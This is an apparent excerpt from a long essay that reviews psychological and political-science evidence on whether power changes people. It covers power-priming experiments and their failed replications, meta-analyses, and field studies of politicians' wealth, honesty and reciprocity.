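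Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, keeps the approach system but argues that power makes people pursue more energetically whatever goal matters to them at the moment. That goal usually comes from their job or their own inclinations, and is mostly not pleasure. A hospital director, for example, will push harder for shorter waiting lists or for a knighthood, depending on which the director wants. This could explain why experiments on power so often produce conflicting results. It also makes the theory harder to test, because attentiveness and inattentiveness to other people can both count as serving some goal.

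Guinote also notes that scholars have traditionally treated power as the freedom to act at will, which people gain when they meet less resistance. She concludes from the research that power changes people as well. The traditional view corresponds roughly to new opportunity, and hers to a change in disposition.

### How power priming works

*From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) introduced the standard version of power priming. Some participants write about a time when they had power over someone. Others write about a time when someone had power over them, or about something neutral, such as a conversation the day before. They all then do a supposedly unrelated task. Other researchers hide words about power in a puzzle or assign roles such as manager and subordinate.

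Galinsky and colleagues tested whether power makes people more likely to act. In one experiment, participants who had held power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack. In another, an annoying fan was running, and participants who had recalled having power were more likely to do something about it. In a third, which set self-interest against the interest of a group, people primed with power were more likely to act, whether acting helped the group or harmed it. These results suggest that power makes people bolder, but they are not evidence that it makes people less moral.

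The method assumes that writing about power makes people feel powerful. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*. In their first experiment, 73 students spent three minutes writing about either a time they had power or an encounter from the previous day. Raters who did not know the students' groups scored how much power each essay showed, and the power essays averaged 5.4 out of 8, against 1.3 for the others. The students had clearly followed the instructions. But when they rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, the power group averaged 3.5 out of 5 and the other group 3.3, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most people probably feel fairly well in charge of an ordinary conversation. In a second experiment, with 70 students, the gap was clearer, at 3.9 against 3.2.

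The prime might even backfire, because someone who struggles to think of a time when he had power may conclude that he rarely has any. The method is also open to Sturm and Antonakis's objection that participants can guess what the researcher expects.

Another problem is that many experiments compare people who remember having power with people who remember being under someone else's. If the two groups differ, it may be because an unpleasant memory made the second group anxious or eager to please. That would be evidence about subordinates, but not about how becoming a minister changes an ordinary citizen.

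### Perspective-taking

The best-known finding comes from a 2006 experiment in which Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld primed 57 students with high or low power, then asked them to write an E on their own foreheads. Students could write the E to look right to someone facing them or to look right from their own point of view, which made it backwards to an onlooker. Of those primed with high power, 33% wrote it from their own point of view, compared with 12% of those primed with low power. The psychologists took this as a sign that power makes people less inclined to consider how things look to others.

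In a second experiment, 42 students read a story in which a colleague's friend recommends a restaurant, the food is poor, and the colleague emails the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The reader knows that this is sarcasm, but the friend has no way of knowing. Students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was. The low-power group gave an average of 4.84 and the high-power group 3.74, so people primed with power were more likely to forget that the friend did not know what they knew.

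Psychologists usually report such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary within the groups. Here the difference is 1.10 and the standard deviation is about 1.43, so d is 0.77. Psychologists consider a d of around 0.8 large and 0.2 small.

In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people, mostly students at 20 American and Canadian institutions. They asked the original researchers for their materials and advice beforehand. The averages were 3.75 for high power and 3.80 for low power, an effect size (d) of 0.03. The confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.10 and does not overlap with the original's, which ran from 0.12 to 1.41.

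Participants did the restaurant task as one of several, in random order, in a session of about half an hour, so other tasks may have weakened the prime. But people who wrote longer essays about power showed no more of an effect than people who wrote shorter ones, and the same sessions produced a strong Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word such as "red" when its letters are blue. Most of the other findings that Ebersole and colleagues repeated also shrank to almost nothing, so experiments on power are hardly unusual in this respect.

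The letter E experiment has fared little better when repeated. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and adapted it for online volunteers in the United States and Britain. Only the American online group differed in the predicted direction. Across all the results, the odds ratio was 0.85, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33. This ratio compares the odds of writing the E one way in the two groups, and equals 1 when power makes no difference. The percentages in the original experiment imply an odds ratio between 3 and 4. The two teams may have counted in opposite directions, but even if the new ratio is inverted, its margin of error only reaches about 1.8. A modest effect is still possible, but one as large as the original is not plausible.

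Simple arithmetic shows how small experiments can exaggerate. With n people in each of two groups, the usual test statistic is roughly

t = d × √(n/2)

and with 21 people in each group, as in the restaurant study if its groups were equal, t has to exceed about 2.02 to count as statistically significant. Since √(21/2) is 3.24, d has to be at least 0.62. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment of this size could only find it by overstating it threefold. If journals prefer significant results, the published effects of small experiments will be large whatever the truth is. To have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2, a researcher needs about 400 people per group.

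### Compassion and the brain's response to others

People who fear power worry more about indifference to suffering than about failure to notice what someone else knows. In 2008, Gerben van Kleef and colleagues studied this by putting 118 students in pairs of strangers, who told each other about something that had caused them great emotional pain. Listeners who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion, and measurements of their heart activity suggested that they were better at calming their own reactions. They were also less interested in getting to know the other person.

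Talking with someone about real pain is much closer to everyday life than drawing an E on your forehead. But van Kleef and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how powerful the students already felt in their dealings with others, rather than giving anyone power. Perhaps feeling powerful dulls compassion, or perhaps people who are less easily upset by others' suffering come to feel more powerful. The result therefore fits the selection explanation as well as it fits a change in disposition.

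In 2014, Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi assigned power at random, using the essay method with about 45 people. The participants then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers sent magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls the hand. Each pulse makes a muscle twitch slightly, and the twitch is usually stronger when a person is watching someone else make a similar movement. Neuroscientists call this increase motor resonance and suspect it helps people understand each other. Participants who had written about having power showed less motor resonance than those who had written about lacking it.

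The experiment measured motor resonance while people watched a hand squeeze a ball, not their response to suffering. Somebody with low motor resonance may still care a great deal about other people, so journalists go much too far when they describe the result as evidence that power damages the brain's capacity for empathy. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment was also smaller than the perspective-taking experiments whose effects later shrank, and it used the same kind of prime. The result needs to be replicated with several hundred people before anyone relies on it.

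Other researchers have found the opposite. Marianne Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall reported in 2009 that giving people power made them more sensitive to others. *Rival or comrade* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) cites this among a growing number of studies in which powerful people pay attention to what others need. Guinote's theory allows for both results, since understanding subordinates can help a manager get things done. If the theory is right, power holders may pay attention to others only as long as they need something from them.

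### Risk and action

Cameron Anderson and Galinsky published five studies in 2006 on whether power makes people take risks. People who felt powerful in general, and people primed to feel powerful, were more optimistic about dangers. Priming also made participants prefer riskier options and report being more willing to have unprotected sex. In a face-to-face negotiation, those with a stronger sense of power revealed more about what they wanted, which is risky because the other side may exploit it. Powerful participants seemed to take more risks because they expected things to turn out well, not because they enjoyed danger more than others did.

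If this holds outside the laboratory, it matters even for honest officials. A finance minister who has never taken a bribe can still ruin a country by assuming a gamble will pay off. But Jon Maner and colleagues reported in 2007 that people with a strong desire for power could become more cautious when they held power they might lose. Priming people by having them remember an old success puts nothing at stake, so it may miss one of the main things that restrain real office-holders, which is having a job to protect.

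The claim about risk also led to a well-known study of power posing, whose main findings later failed to replicate. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had 42 people hold either two expansive poses, such as sitting with their feet on a desk, or two cramped ones, for a minute each. The researchers reported that the expansive poses raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people more willing to gamble. 86% of people in the expansive poses took a small bet, compared with 60% of those in cramped ones. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people and found no effect on hormones or risk-taking. In 2016 Carney said she no longer believed the effects were real.

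In the replication by Ranehill and colleagues, people said they felt more powerful after the expansive poses, but they did not behave differently. A change in reported feelings is therefore weak evidence of a change in conduct, and much of the research on power relies on self-reports.

Cusack and colleagues tested whether feeling powerful improves people's aim. Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich had reported in 2012 that priming people to feel powerful improved their performance at golf (d = 0.71) and darts (d = 0.73), in two experiments with about 80 people in total. Cusack and colleagues tried golf twice, doubling the distance the second time because their students had found the first version too easy. They then tried other tasks online, such as tracing a drawing while seeing only its mirror image. Across 603 people, the average effect on motor skill was 0.09, with a margin of error from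 −0.07 to 0.22. Including the original experiments raises the average to 0.19, with a margin of error that just excludes zero.

The groups that differed most in how powerful they felt were not the ones that differed most in putting performance, so any small effect of the prime may not come from power. Writing about a success could also cheer people up or give them confidence. Researchers who used the same prime to study cheating or compassion would have the same trouble identifying the cause of their results.

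Psychologists have disagreed about how to interpret a replication of a study on two kinds of power. Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel distinguished social power, meaning influence over others, from personal power, meaning freedom from others' influence. In 2009 they reported, from an experiment with 113 people, that the two had opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on approach, the tendency central to Keltner and colleagues' theory. Mayiwar and Lai repeated the experiment with 295 people in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019). Social power again led to less stereotyping than personal power, but neither differed significantly from a neutral condition, and the effects were much smaller than in the original. Neither kind of power increased approach.

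In a published reply, *Social and Personal Power*, the original team argued that these results largely supported them. They said the effect on stereotyping was weaker because the measure was unreliable, and the effect on approach was missing because the instructions had changed. They also counted the similar levels of approach under the two kinds of power as a successful replication. But the levels would also be similar if neither kind of power had any effect. Their point about stereotyping is stronger, because the contrast between social and personal power was the original paper's main idea and it did appear again, though more weakly.

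### Hypocrisy

*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reports five experiments with 338 Dutch students in all. In the first, 61 students wrote about having or lacking power. Half of them then judged whether it is acceptable to claim too much in travel expenses. The other half rolled two ten-sided dice in a private cubicle and reported the result, from 0 to 99, which decided how many tickets they got in a lottery for cash prizes. Nobody checked the rolls, but honest reports should average about 50, so a higher average means that some people lied.

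The high-power students claimed more lottery tickets than the low-power students. They also judged fiddling expenses more harshly, although this difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08). Because no student did both tasks, the experiment does not show that anyone condemned an act and then committed it. The tasks also involved different offences, fiddling expenses in one and misreporting dice in the other.

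In each of the next three experiments, students rated on a nine-point scale how acceptable an offence would be if they committed it themselves, or if somebody else did. The offences were speeding to an appointment, leaving income off a tax return and keeping a stolen bicycle that the thief had abandoned. Students with power were more lenient towards themselves than towards others by 1.3 points for speeding, 0.9 for the tax return and 1.5 for the bicycle. Students without power were not more lenient towards themselves, and in two of the three experiments they judged themselves more harshly than they judged others. The psychologists had not expected this and named it "hypercrisy".

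In the fifth experiment, 105 students recalled having power that they had felt either entitled or not entitled to. Those who had felt entitled were again easier on themselves than on others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Those who had felt undeserving were stricter with themselves than with others. If this is right, the danger comes more from believing that one deserves power than from having it, and winning an election can encourage that belief.

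There is reason for caution about the hypocrisy paper because its second author, Stapel, then a prominent social psychologist at Tilburg University, was found in 2011 to have been inventing data for years. Levelt, who chaired the investigation, found fraud in 55 of Stapel's 137 publications and serious evidence of it in another ten. The hypocrisy paper does not appear to be one of them, and the journal has not retracted it. Lammers, its first author, wrote his doctorate under Stapel, but told Scientific American that he had worked independently and collected all his doctoral data himself.

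The investigators had noticed that Stapel's data tended to show large effects and almost always supported his hypotheses. In the hypocrisy paper, several results narrowly miss significance and one pattern surprised the authors. This is mildly reassuring, because someone inventing data could have produced stronger results. However, some of the printed statistics are inconsistent. The tax experiment had 88 people in four groups, so its test should have 84 degrees of freedom (the number of people minus the number of groups), but the paper reports 68. For the bicycle experiment, which had 42 participants, it reports 70 instead of 38. The bicycle figure looks like a misprint, because the rest of that result fits 38. In the tax experiment, the reported effect size fits 68, as if some participants were missing from the main test. Mistakes of this kind are common in psychology and do not point to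 fraud.

Even if the results are taken at face value, most of the evidence comes from small groups of students rating imaginary offences, with about ten people in each condition of the speeding and bicycle experiments. The Swiss money game is a better test of whether people do what they condemn, because its leaders took real money after saying it was wrong to do so.

### Pooling hundreds of studies

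No single experiment settles much, so researchers have combined their results. The largest attempt is *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, a meta-analysis led by the management scholar Tyler Sabey and published in *Psychological Bulletin* in October 2025. It covers 432 manuscripts, 813 separate samples and 269,534 people. Sabey and his colleagues concluded that the evidence supports Keltner's theory well. Power is associated with more attention to rewards, quicker thinking, better moods and freer behaviour. These links are stronger than those between power and reduced fear or caution.

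They also asked how power affects behaviour, and found that it works mainly through emotion. Sabey explains in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* that psychologists used to think power mainly altered thinking, but pride, happiness and a lack of fear now seem to matter more. Researchers estimate this indirect effect by multiplying the effect of power on emotion by the strength of the link between emotion and behaviour. An experiment can establish the first by assigning power at random, but the second is usually only a correlation because the emotions weren't assigned. Cheerful people may act boldly for reasons other than their cheerfulness, so the finding that emotion matters more than thinking is less secure than the finding that powerful people tend to feel good.

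A large total number of participants does not remove the problem with small published experiments. Suppose that the true effect is 0.2 and that journals have printed 50 studies with 21 people per group, all of them significant in the expected direction. Each study will show an effect above 0.6, and so will their average, however precise it is. Statisticians can try to correct for the unpublished studies, but they have to make assumptions about which ones are missing. The overestimate may be large, since the effect was 0.77 in the original restaurant experiment but 0.03 in one large repeat.

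"Power is like caffeine," Sabey told his business school, meaning that it strengthens tendencies people already have. He advises companies to choose or train good people before giving them power, so that it brings out good behaviour. As evidence, the school notes that power is associated with helping and speaking up, but also with aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

This does not quite establish that power amplifies a person's existing traits. If power made everyone less inhibited, studies of helping would find more helping and studies of aggression more aggression, even if the same people were doing both. To show amplification, a researcher has to measure a trait first and then see whether power widens the gap between people with and without it. Suppose honest people take 10 points from a common fund and dishonest people take 20. If power doubles what each person takes, they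 will take 20 and 40, and the gap grows from 10 to 20. If it adds 15 points for everyone, they will take 25 and 35, and the gap stays at 10. In the second case, choosing honest people still helps, but power makes them behave worse too.

Experiments that measured people's traits before giving them power have produced conflicting results. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh found that power had opposite effects on communal and exchange-oriented people, which goes beyond amplification. In the Swiss money game, however, leaders' honesty made little difference to how they responded to added power. That game used real money and gave leaders real control, so the caffeine comparison is far from settled.

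Power also has a weaker effect on helping than the caffeine comparison suggests. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results from experiments that briefly made participants feel powerful. The results came from 48 papers and covered 14,871 people. Feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on how much people helped or shared. This finding did not depend on how researchers induced the feeling or on whether a study had been published, which is some reassurance that missing studies did not distort it. The effect did vary with how visible the behaviour was to others and with the kind of appeal people received. Opposite effects may have cancelled out, but one would not expect an average near zero if feeling powerful made people generally selfish.

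### From a few minutes of power to years in office

Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 261 results from 154 studies to compare objective power, such as a chief executive's, with people's own sense of being powerful. The sense of power predicted behaviour better. Objective power directly increased inhibited behaviour, the reverse of what Keltner and colleagues had predicted. That makes sense if office brings duties, scrutiny and something to lose, none of which come with the feeling of power that a priming experiment produces. Creighton took this view of office when he described the popes as constrained by their institution.

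Most of the research still concerns power created for an experiment. Feenstra and colleagues reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's treatment of others. In 279 of them, or 82%, the researchers created the power themselves, with a prime, a role or something similar. Only 56 studies measured the power people had in their ordinary lives, and some of those did so by asking people how powerful they felt. In 163 of the 279 experiments, the researchers varied the participant's power without specifying how much power the other person had. The students who wrote an E on their foreheads had no power over any particular person, unlike a mayor, who has power over people who want building permits.

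Time is the larger difference. Suppose that each day in office makes a person slightly less considerate, by 0.05 standard deviations, far too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. If the change wears off overnight, it will never exceed 0.05, however long the person serves. If 90% of it remains the next morning, it builds up towards

0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.5

which is ten times as large and would be obvious to everyone at the town hall. The two officials would look identical after one day. So a null result from a half-hour experiment cannot rule out slow corruption, and a positive one cannot show that it happens, because what matters is how much of the change survives until the next day. People can also get used to power, in which case the first thrill would exaggerate its lasting effect.

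## Studies of officials in and out of office

Real officials hold power for years and wanted it enough to campaign for it. But they aren't chosen at random, so any difference between them and other people may again be due to selection. Comparing mayors with the people they govern shows only the total difference, which combines the effect of holding office with any difference that existed beforehand.

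### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

Losing candidates make a better comparison group than the general public, because they wanted the job too. But winners and losers still differ. *MPs for Sale?* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2009), a study of British politicians, gives two reasons. Voters may like qualities that tend to go with wealth or talent. Rich and able people also give up more by running for office, so they tend to run only for seats they expect to win. The second reason alone could make winners die richer than losers, even if voters ignored the candidates' qualities and office paid nothing.

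Regression discontinuity deals with much of this problem by comparing people just above and just below a cutoff, which in an election is the number of votes it takes to win. A candidate who wins by 12 votes could easily have lost if it had rained in a different part of town. Narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore be alike on average in everything except the office, including qualities that nobody has measured. If m is a candidate's margin of victory, negative for losers, then

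effect of office = average outcome just above m = 0 − average outcome just below m = 0

Suppose that candidates' eventual wealth, in thousands of pounds, is 300 + 4m, where m is the margin of victory in percentage points (negative for losers), plus another 50 for those who win. People who won by 10 points will average 390 and people who lost by 10 will average 260. The gap is 130, but 80 of that comes from differences that existed before the election. Among people who won or lost by one point, the averages are 354 and 296, so the gap is 58, and prior differences account for 8 of it. At the cutoff, the gap is 50, which is the effect of winning office. Very close elections are rare, so researchers usually include some wider margins, fit a line to each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

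The method fails if some candidates can control the exact result, for example by having allies run the recount. It also provides little evidence about politicians with safe seats, whose races are never close. Narrow losers may also behave differently from people who never had power, because voters have just rejected them.

Even when it works, regression discontinuity removes only selection. The jump at the cutoff still mixes new opportunity with any change in disposition.

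### Zambian politicians and the repayment of favours

Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an earlier election and had them play games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to repay what other people do for you. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers removed most of the selection effect, and the games gave everyone the same choices whether or not they held office.

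Economists usually measure reciprocity with a trust game. One player gets some money, say $10, and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player then decides how much, if anything, to give back. A second player who always returns half will give back $3 if the first player sent $2, and $15 if the first player sent all $10. Someone who gives back $5 in both cases is generous but not reciprocal, because the amount does not depend on what the first player did.

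Enemark and colleagues found that holding office made politicians more reciprocal. Neither selection nor a difference in options easily explains this, so it is some of the best evidence from real politicians that office changes disposition. But the gap may have arisen because losing made the defeated candidates less reciprocal. Sitting politicians may also have treated the study's game as part of their job, where a reputation for repaying favours is valuable.

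Enemark and colleagues point out that most political exchange depends on reciprocity, including vote trading between legislators, help for constituents and the sale of public resources for private gain. More reciprocity therefore does not necessarily mean more corruption. A councillor who votes for a colleague's road this month in return for support for a clinic next month has to trust the colleague, because no court will enforce the bargain. A builder who bribes an official before the official awards a contract has to trust the official for the same reason. Someone who never returned favours would be hard to bribe, but colleagues would also struggle to work with them.

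In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had citizens in northern Mozambique play a game in which they could bribe their actual local leaders. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had separately observed taking community money, and those leaders were likely to reciprocate. The researchers also found that corrupt behaviour in the game involved some trust, which a standard trust game could measure.

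How a politician got the job may affect whom the politician rewards. Drazen and Ozbay (2019), in *Does "being chosen to lead" induce non-selfish behavior?*, studied this in a laboratory with groups of two candidates and one ordinary citizen. Each person had a favourite point on a line and earned less the further the group's policy was from it. The leader, who was either elected by the citizen or appointed at random, picked the policy. Candidates made no campaign promises, leaders served only one term, and the citizen knew nothing about the candidates except their favourite points.

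Elected leaders moved away from their own favourite policy in 40% of 395 decisions, compared with 25% of 398 for appointed leaders. When elected leaders gave something up, they favoured the citizen who had voted for them over the losing candidate. Appointed leaders showed no clear preference. Both kinds of leader had the same power and options, so how they gained power must have affected what they wanted to do with it.

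This is encouraging for democracy, but a leader who owes the job to a rich donor may feel grateful to the donor instead. The experiment also had only one voter, whose vote decided the result, so a mayor with 20,000 voters may not feel much gratitude towards any of them.

### Who wants to work for the government

Other researchers have studied selection directly, by measuring the honesty of people who have not yet entered public service. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results. The students earned half a rupee for each point they reported. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but honest totals would average 147, with a standard deviation of about 11. Only about one honest student in 100 would reach 173 by luck, yet 34% of the students reported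 at least that many points.

Students who appeared to cheat on a dice task were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. To test whether the task predicted behavior at work, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses. Inspectors had checked the nurses' attendance in surprise visits over two years. Nurses who reported above-median dice totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent, meaning they drew pay for a day they had not worked.

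These differences are modest, and students who want government jobs won't necessarily get them. India selects many civil servants by examination, and Hanna and Wang found that choosing the most able applicants would not change average honesty. The nurses, who already had government jobs, cheated much less than the students, with only 9% reaching 173. But they played for sweets instead of cash, and they played at work, where they may have felt less comfortable lying.

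*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite pattern in Denmark. It surveyed students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen, about half of whom could expect to work for the state. The students won money by guessing dice rolls, but they reported each guess after seeing the roll, so they could cheat. Between 14% and 17% barely cheated, while 17% to 23% cheated almost every time. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the rest.

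Money seems to be much of the explanation. Students who gave more away in a dictator game were more honest and more interested in public service, while those who cared most about pay were less honest and preferred the private sector. Accounting for these two motives reduced the link between honesty and career choice by 30%. Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between public and private jobs at various hypothetical salaries. Higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students. Raising officials' salaries to reduce their need for bribes might therefore attract less honest applicants, at least in Denmark.

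The Indian and Danish results are compatible if dishonest people go where they expect to make money. In India, a government post can bring bribes or a salary for staying at home. Danish officials have fewer such chances and earn less than they could in business. Who applies for government jobs would then depend partly on how easily they can profit dishonestly, so an audit that makes stealing harder would also change who applies.

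*Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior* reports randomised trials in five countries that tested whether the culture of an honest civil service makes people more honest after they join, which would be a change in disposition. The paper concludes that it does not. The trials used priming to remind public employees of their professional identity, so the result is better evidence about the effect of a brief reminder than about the effect of twenty years in a ministry.

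### Wealth gained in office

Nigel Lawson resigned as Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer in October 1989. Four months later, while still an MP, he became a non-executive director of Barclays Bank on £100,000 a year, about four times his parliamentary salary. To find out how common such gains were, Eggers and Hainmueller looked up the estates of politicians who had first stood for Parliament between 1950 and 1970 and had since died. Estates include money that politicians made after they left the Commons. The researchers found 165 people who had won a seat and 262 who had come within 10,000 votes of winning one. The table gives their median wealth at death, in 2007 pounds.

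| Party | MPs | Losing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | £483,000 | £251,000 |
| Labour | £255,000 | £244,000 |

These raw figures could still reflect selection, for instance if the Conservatives gave their best seats to rich men. Eggers and Hainmueller therefore matched winners with losers of similar age, education and occupation, and separately used regression discontinuity. With both methods, they found that serving in Parliament almost doubled the wealth of Conservatives and had no detectable effect on the wealth of Labour politicians.

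Most of the Conservatives' extra money probably came from lawful work for companies that wanted political knowledge and connections. Winning a seat more than tripled a Conservative's chance of later becoming a director of a listed company. MPs' salaries were too modest to explain the gain, and winning did not affect how long people lived, so it did not give them more years to save. Eggers and Hainmueller suggest that Labour MPs had fewer such offers because trade unions financed the party and kept its MPs loyal to the unions.

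The difference between the parties is better explained by new opportunities than by a change in disposition. If sitting in Parliament by itself made people greedier, Labour MPs should have become richer too. Conservatives may also have cared more about money to begin with and so made more use of the same chances. In that case, office still provided the opportunity, but whether an MP took it depended on character.

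Indian law requires candidates to declare their assets, so researchers can compare a politician's wealth from one election to the next. In *The Private Returns to Public Office*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014) found that the assets of winning state politicians grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of runners-up, including in close elections. After a five-year term, a winner would be roughly 15% to 25% richer than a runner-up who started with the same amount.

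The winners' advantage was larger in more corrupt states and among ministers, who have more favours to sell. This fits well with the explanation that office gives people new opportunities, although legal business contacts could account for some of the advantage. The declarations are also imperfect evidence, because politicians fill them in themselves and only those who stand again have to file a second one. Politicians who have become suspiciously rich can avoid the second declaration by retiring, which would make the estimate too low. Runners-up may be more likely to leave politics when their businesses are doing well, which would make it too high.

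Bhavnani, in *Corruption Among India's Politicians*, found a similar figure of 4% to 6% a year in state and national elections, but called his results modest and statistically fragile. He judged that between 4% and 9% of winners had gained more than they could have earned legitimately. An average gain can therefore come from a minority who make a great deal, while most make little or nothing.

Holding office does not raise politicians' incomes everywhere. In *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, Berg (2020) compared Swedish local politicians who narrowly won a seat with others from the same party who narrowly missed one. Winning had no effect on their income in the short or long run. Swedish councillors are elected, as Indian state politicians are, so winning an election cannot be enough by itself to make a politician rich.

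### Re-election and scrutiny

The best-known evidence on accountability comes from Brazil. Mayors there can serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors have to think about the voters. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery spent federal money. Using the audit reports, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2011 that mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27% less than those who could not.

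Second-term mayors have also already won re-election, so they may be more skilled at politics, and perhaps at corruption, than first-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared them with only those first-term mayors who went on to win a second term, and still found more corruption among the second-term mayors. It is harder to rule out that four extra years in power had made them more corrupt. They tried to adjust for differences in political experience, but mayors reach a term limit only after time in office, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate completely.

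A lack of opponents seems to have a similar effect to a term limit. Notsu, Semma and Harada (2025), in *Complete Loss of Competition*, studied Japanese municipalities, where mayoral elections often have only one candidate. Mayors who won without a contest later openly raised their own salaries. They had learned that nobody was ready to run against them, and perhaps that nobody would object.

More power can even mean fewer favours if it brings more attention. In *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms*, Do, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the share prices of companies connected to former classmates of candidates for the US Congress. A candidate's narrow victory lowered the share price of a connected company by 1.9% to 3.2% relative to a narrow defeat. They attribute this to closer media scrutiny, which makes politicians in higher office less useful to their friends.

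*Politicians, institutional incentives, and citizen welfare*, a 2024 experiment in rural India by Banerjee, Iversen and colleagues, tested whether village politicians respond to scrutiny in the same way as their neighbours. Each decision-maker could divide 1,000 rupees, about $15.50, with a recipient. In one version, the researchers hid selfish choices by letting chance decide the outcome 80% of the time, giving the whole sum to one person or the other. A recipient who got nothing could not tell whether the decision-maker or chance was responsible. In the more visible version, chance decided only 10% of the time. Some pairs also greeted each other first, and some decision-makers had to promise the recipient an amount beforehand. The table shows the average share that decision-makers gave away.

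| Situation | Politicians | Other villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden choice, no meeting | about 1% | about 1% |
| Hidden choice, no meeting, promise | about 8% | about 4% |
| Hidden choice, after meeting | about a third | about a third |
| Hidden choice, after meeting, promise | about 50% | about 31% |
| Visible choice, after meeting | 39% | 55% |

When nobody could identify a selfish choice, 87% of the politicians and 93% of the other villagers gave nothing, which is close to Glaucon's prediction about the ring of Gyges. A brief hello made both groups much more generous. A promise also had a strong effect on the politicians, while visibility had a strong effect on the other villagers. Banerjee and colleagues had reason to expect the reverse, because politicians live under scrutiny.

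This experiment compares politicians with citizens, so it cannot show whether the politicians learned to keep promises in office or whether villagers elect people who already do. Either way, safeguards that restrain ordinary people may work less well on officials, and students are a poor group on which to test them.

### Following politicians over time

The most direct test of whether office changes people would measure the same people before and after they first take office. Such evidence is scarce, partly because researchers can't know in advance who will win, so they would have to test a large number of candidates to end up with a few dozen officials.

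In *Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty*, Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues (2021) compared 195 newly elected village councillors in West Bengal with 205 who had served at least one term, about three months after the 2018 council elections. Each councillor threw a die 30 times in private and was paid for every six they reported, so an honest person would report five sixes on average.

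Experienced men reported about as many sixes as new men. New women councillors reported fewer sixes than the men did, but experienced women reported significantly more. The experienced women also expressed a stronger dislike of corruption than the new ones, even though they behaved worse. Similarly, leaders in the Swiss money game took what they had said a leader should not take.

Everyone had the same die and the same privacy, so new options in office cannot explain the difference. The experienced women were no less generous or trustworthy in other games, but they were more willing to take risks. Chaudhuri and colleagues think this is the main change, and they found it chiefly among women who did not come from political families. On this account, the women cared about others as much as before but became less afraid of the consequences of cheating. This roughly fits Keltner and colleagues'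 theory that power weakens inhibition.

Of the 205 experienced councillors, 161 had just left the council, so if office did change the women, the change lasted at least a few months after they left. But the new and experienced councillors were different people who had first won their seats at different elections, so the women who entered politics earlier may have been bolder from the start. According to Banerjee and colleagues, an earlier study by Chaudhuri's group found that newly elected politicians were less dishonest than ordinary citizens. Together, the two results suggest that villagers elect fairly honest people, and that some of them then become less honest.

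Most studies that follow the same politicians begin after they have entered politics. *The Endurance of Politicians' Values over Four Decades*, by Donald Searing, William Jacoby and others, is one of the longest. According to PoliSciData's summary, the politicians' core values hardly changed over their careers, which the researchers took as evidence that such values settle by a person's thirties. This counts against the idea that power slowly changes what politicians believe. We can infer less about their conduct, since the experienced women in West Bengal had stricter views than the new ones and still cheated more. The study would also miss any change in the first months of a political career.

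Yackee studied 951 heads of American state agencies before and after their elected superiors changed party. Those who stayed in their jobs tended to shift their own party identification towards that of the new superiors. They had authority throughout, so gaining power did not cause the shift. But it does show that officials' stated loyalties can change after appointment as they adapt to whoever is above them.

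### The claim of a "hubris syndrome"

In 2009 David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that long, successful spells in power can give heads of government a personality disorder, which they named hubris syndrome. They listed 14 symptoms, including using the royal "we", identifying oneself with the nation, and believing that history or God will vindicate one's decisions. A diagnosis required at least three symptoms, including at least one of the five they considered unique to the syndrome.

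Owen and Davidson then reviewed biographical and historical accounts of American presidents and British prime ministers from the previous hundred years. They concluded that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed the syndrome. They argued that it appears only after a person gains power and usually fades after the person leaves power. That would distinguish it from ordinary narcissism, which tends to appear by early adulthood.

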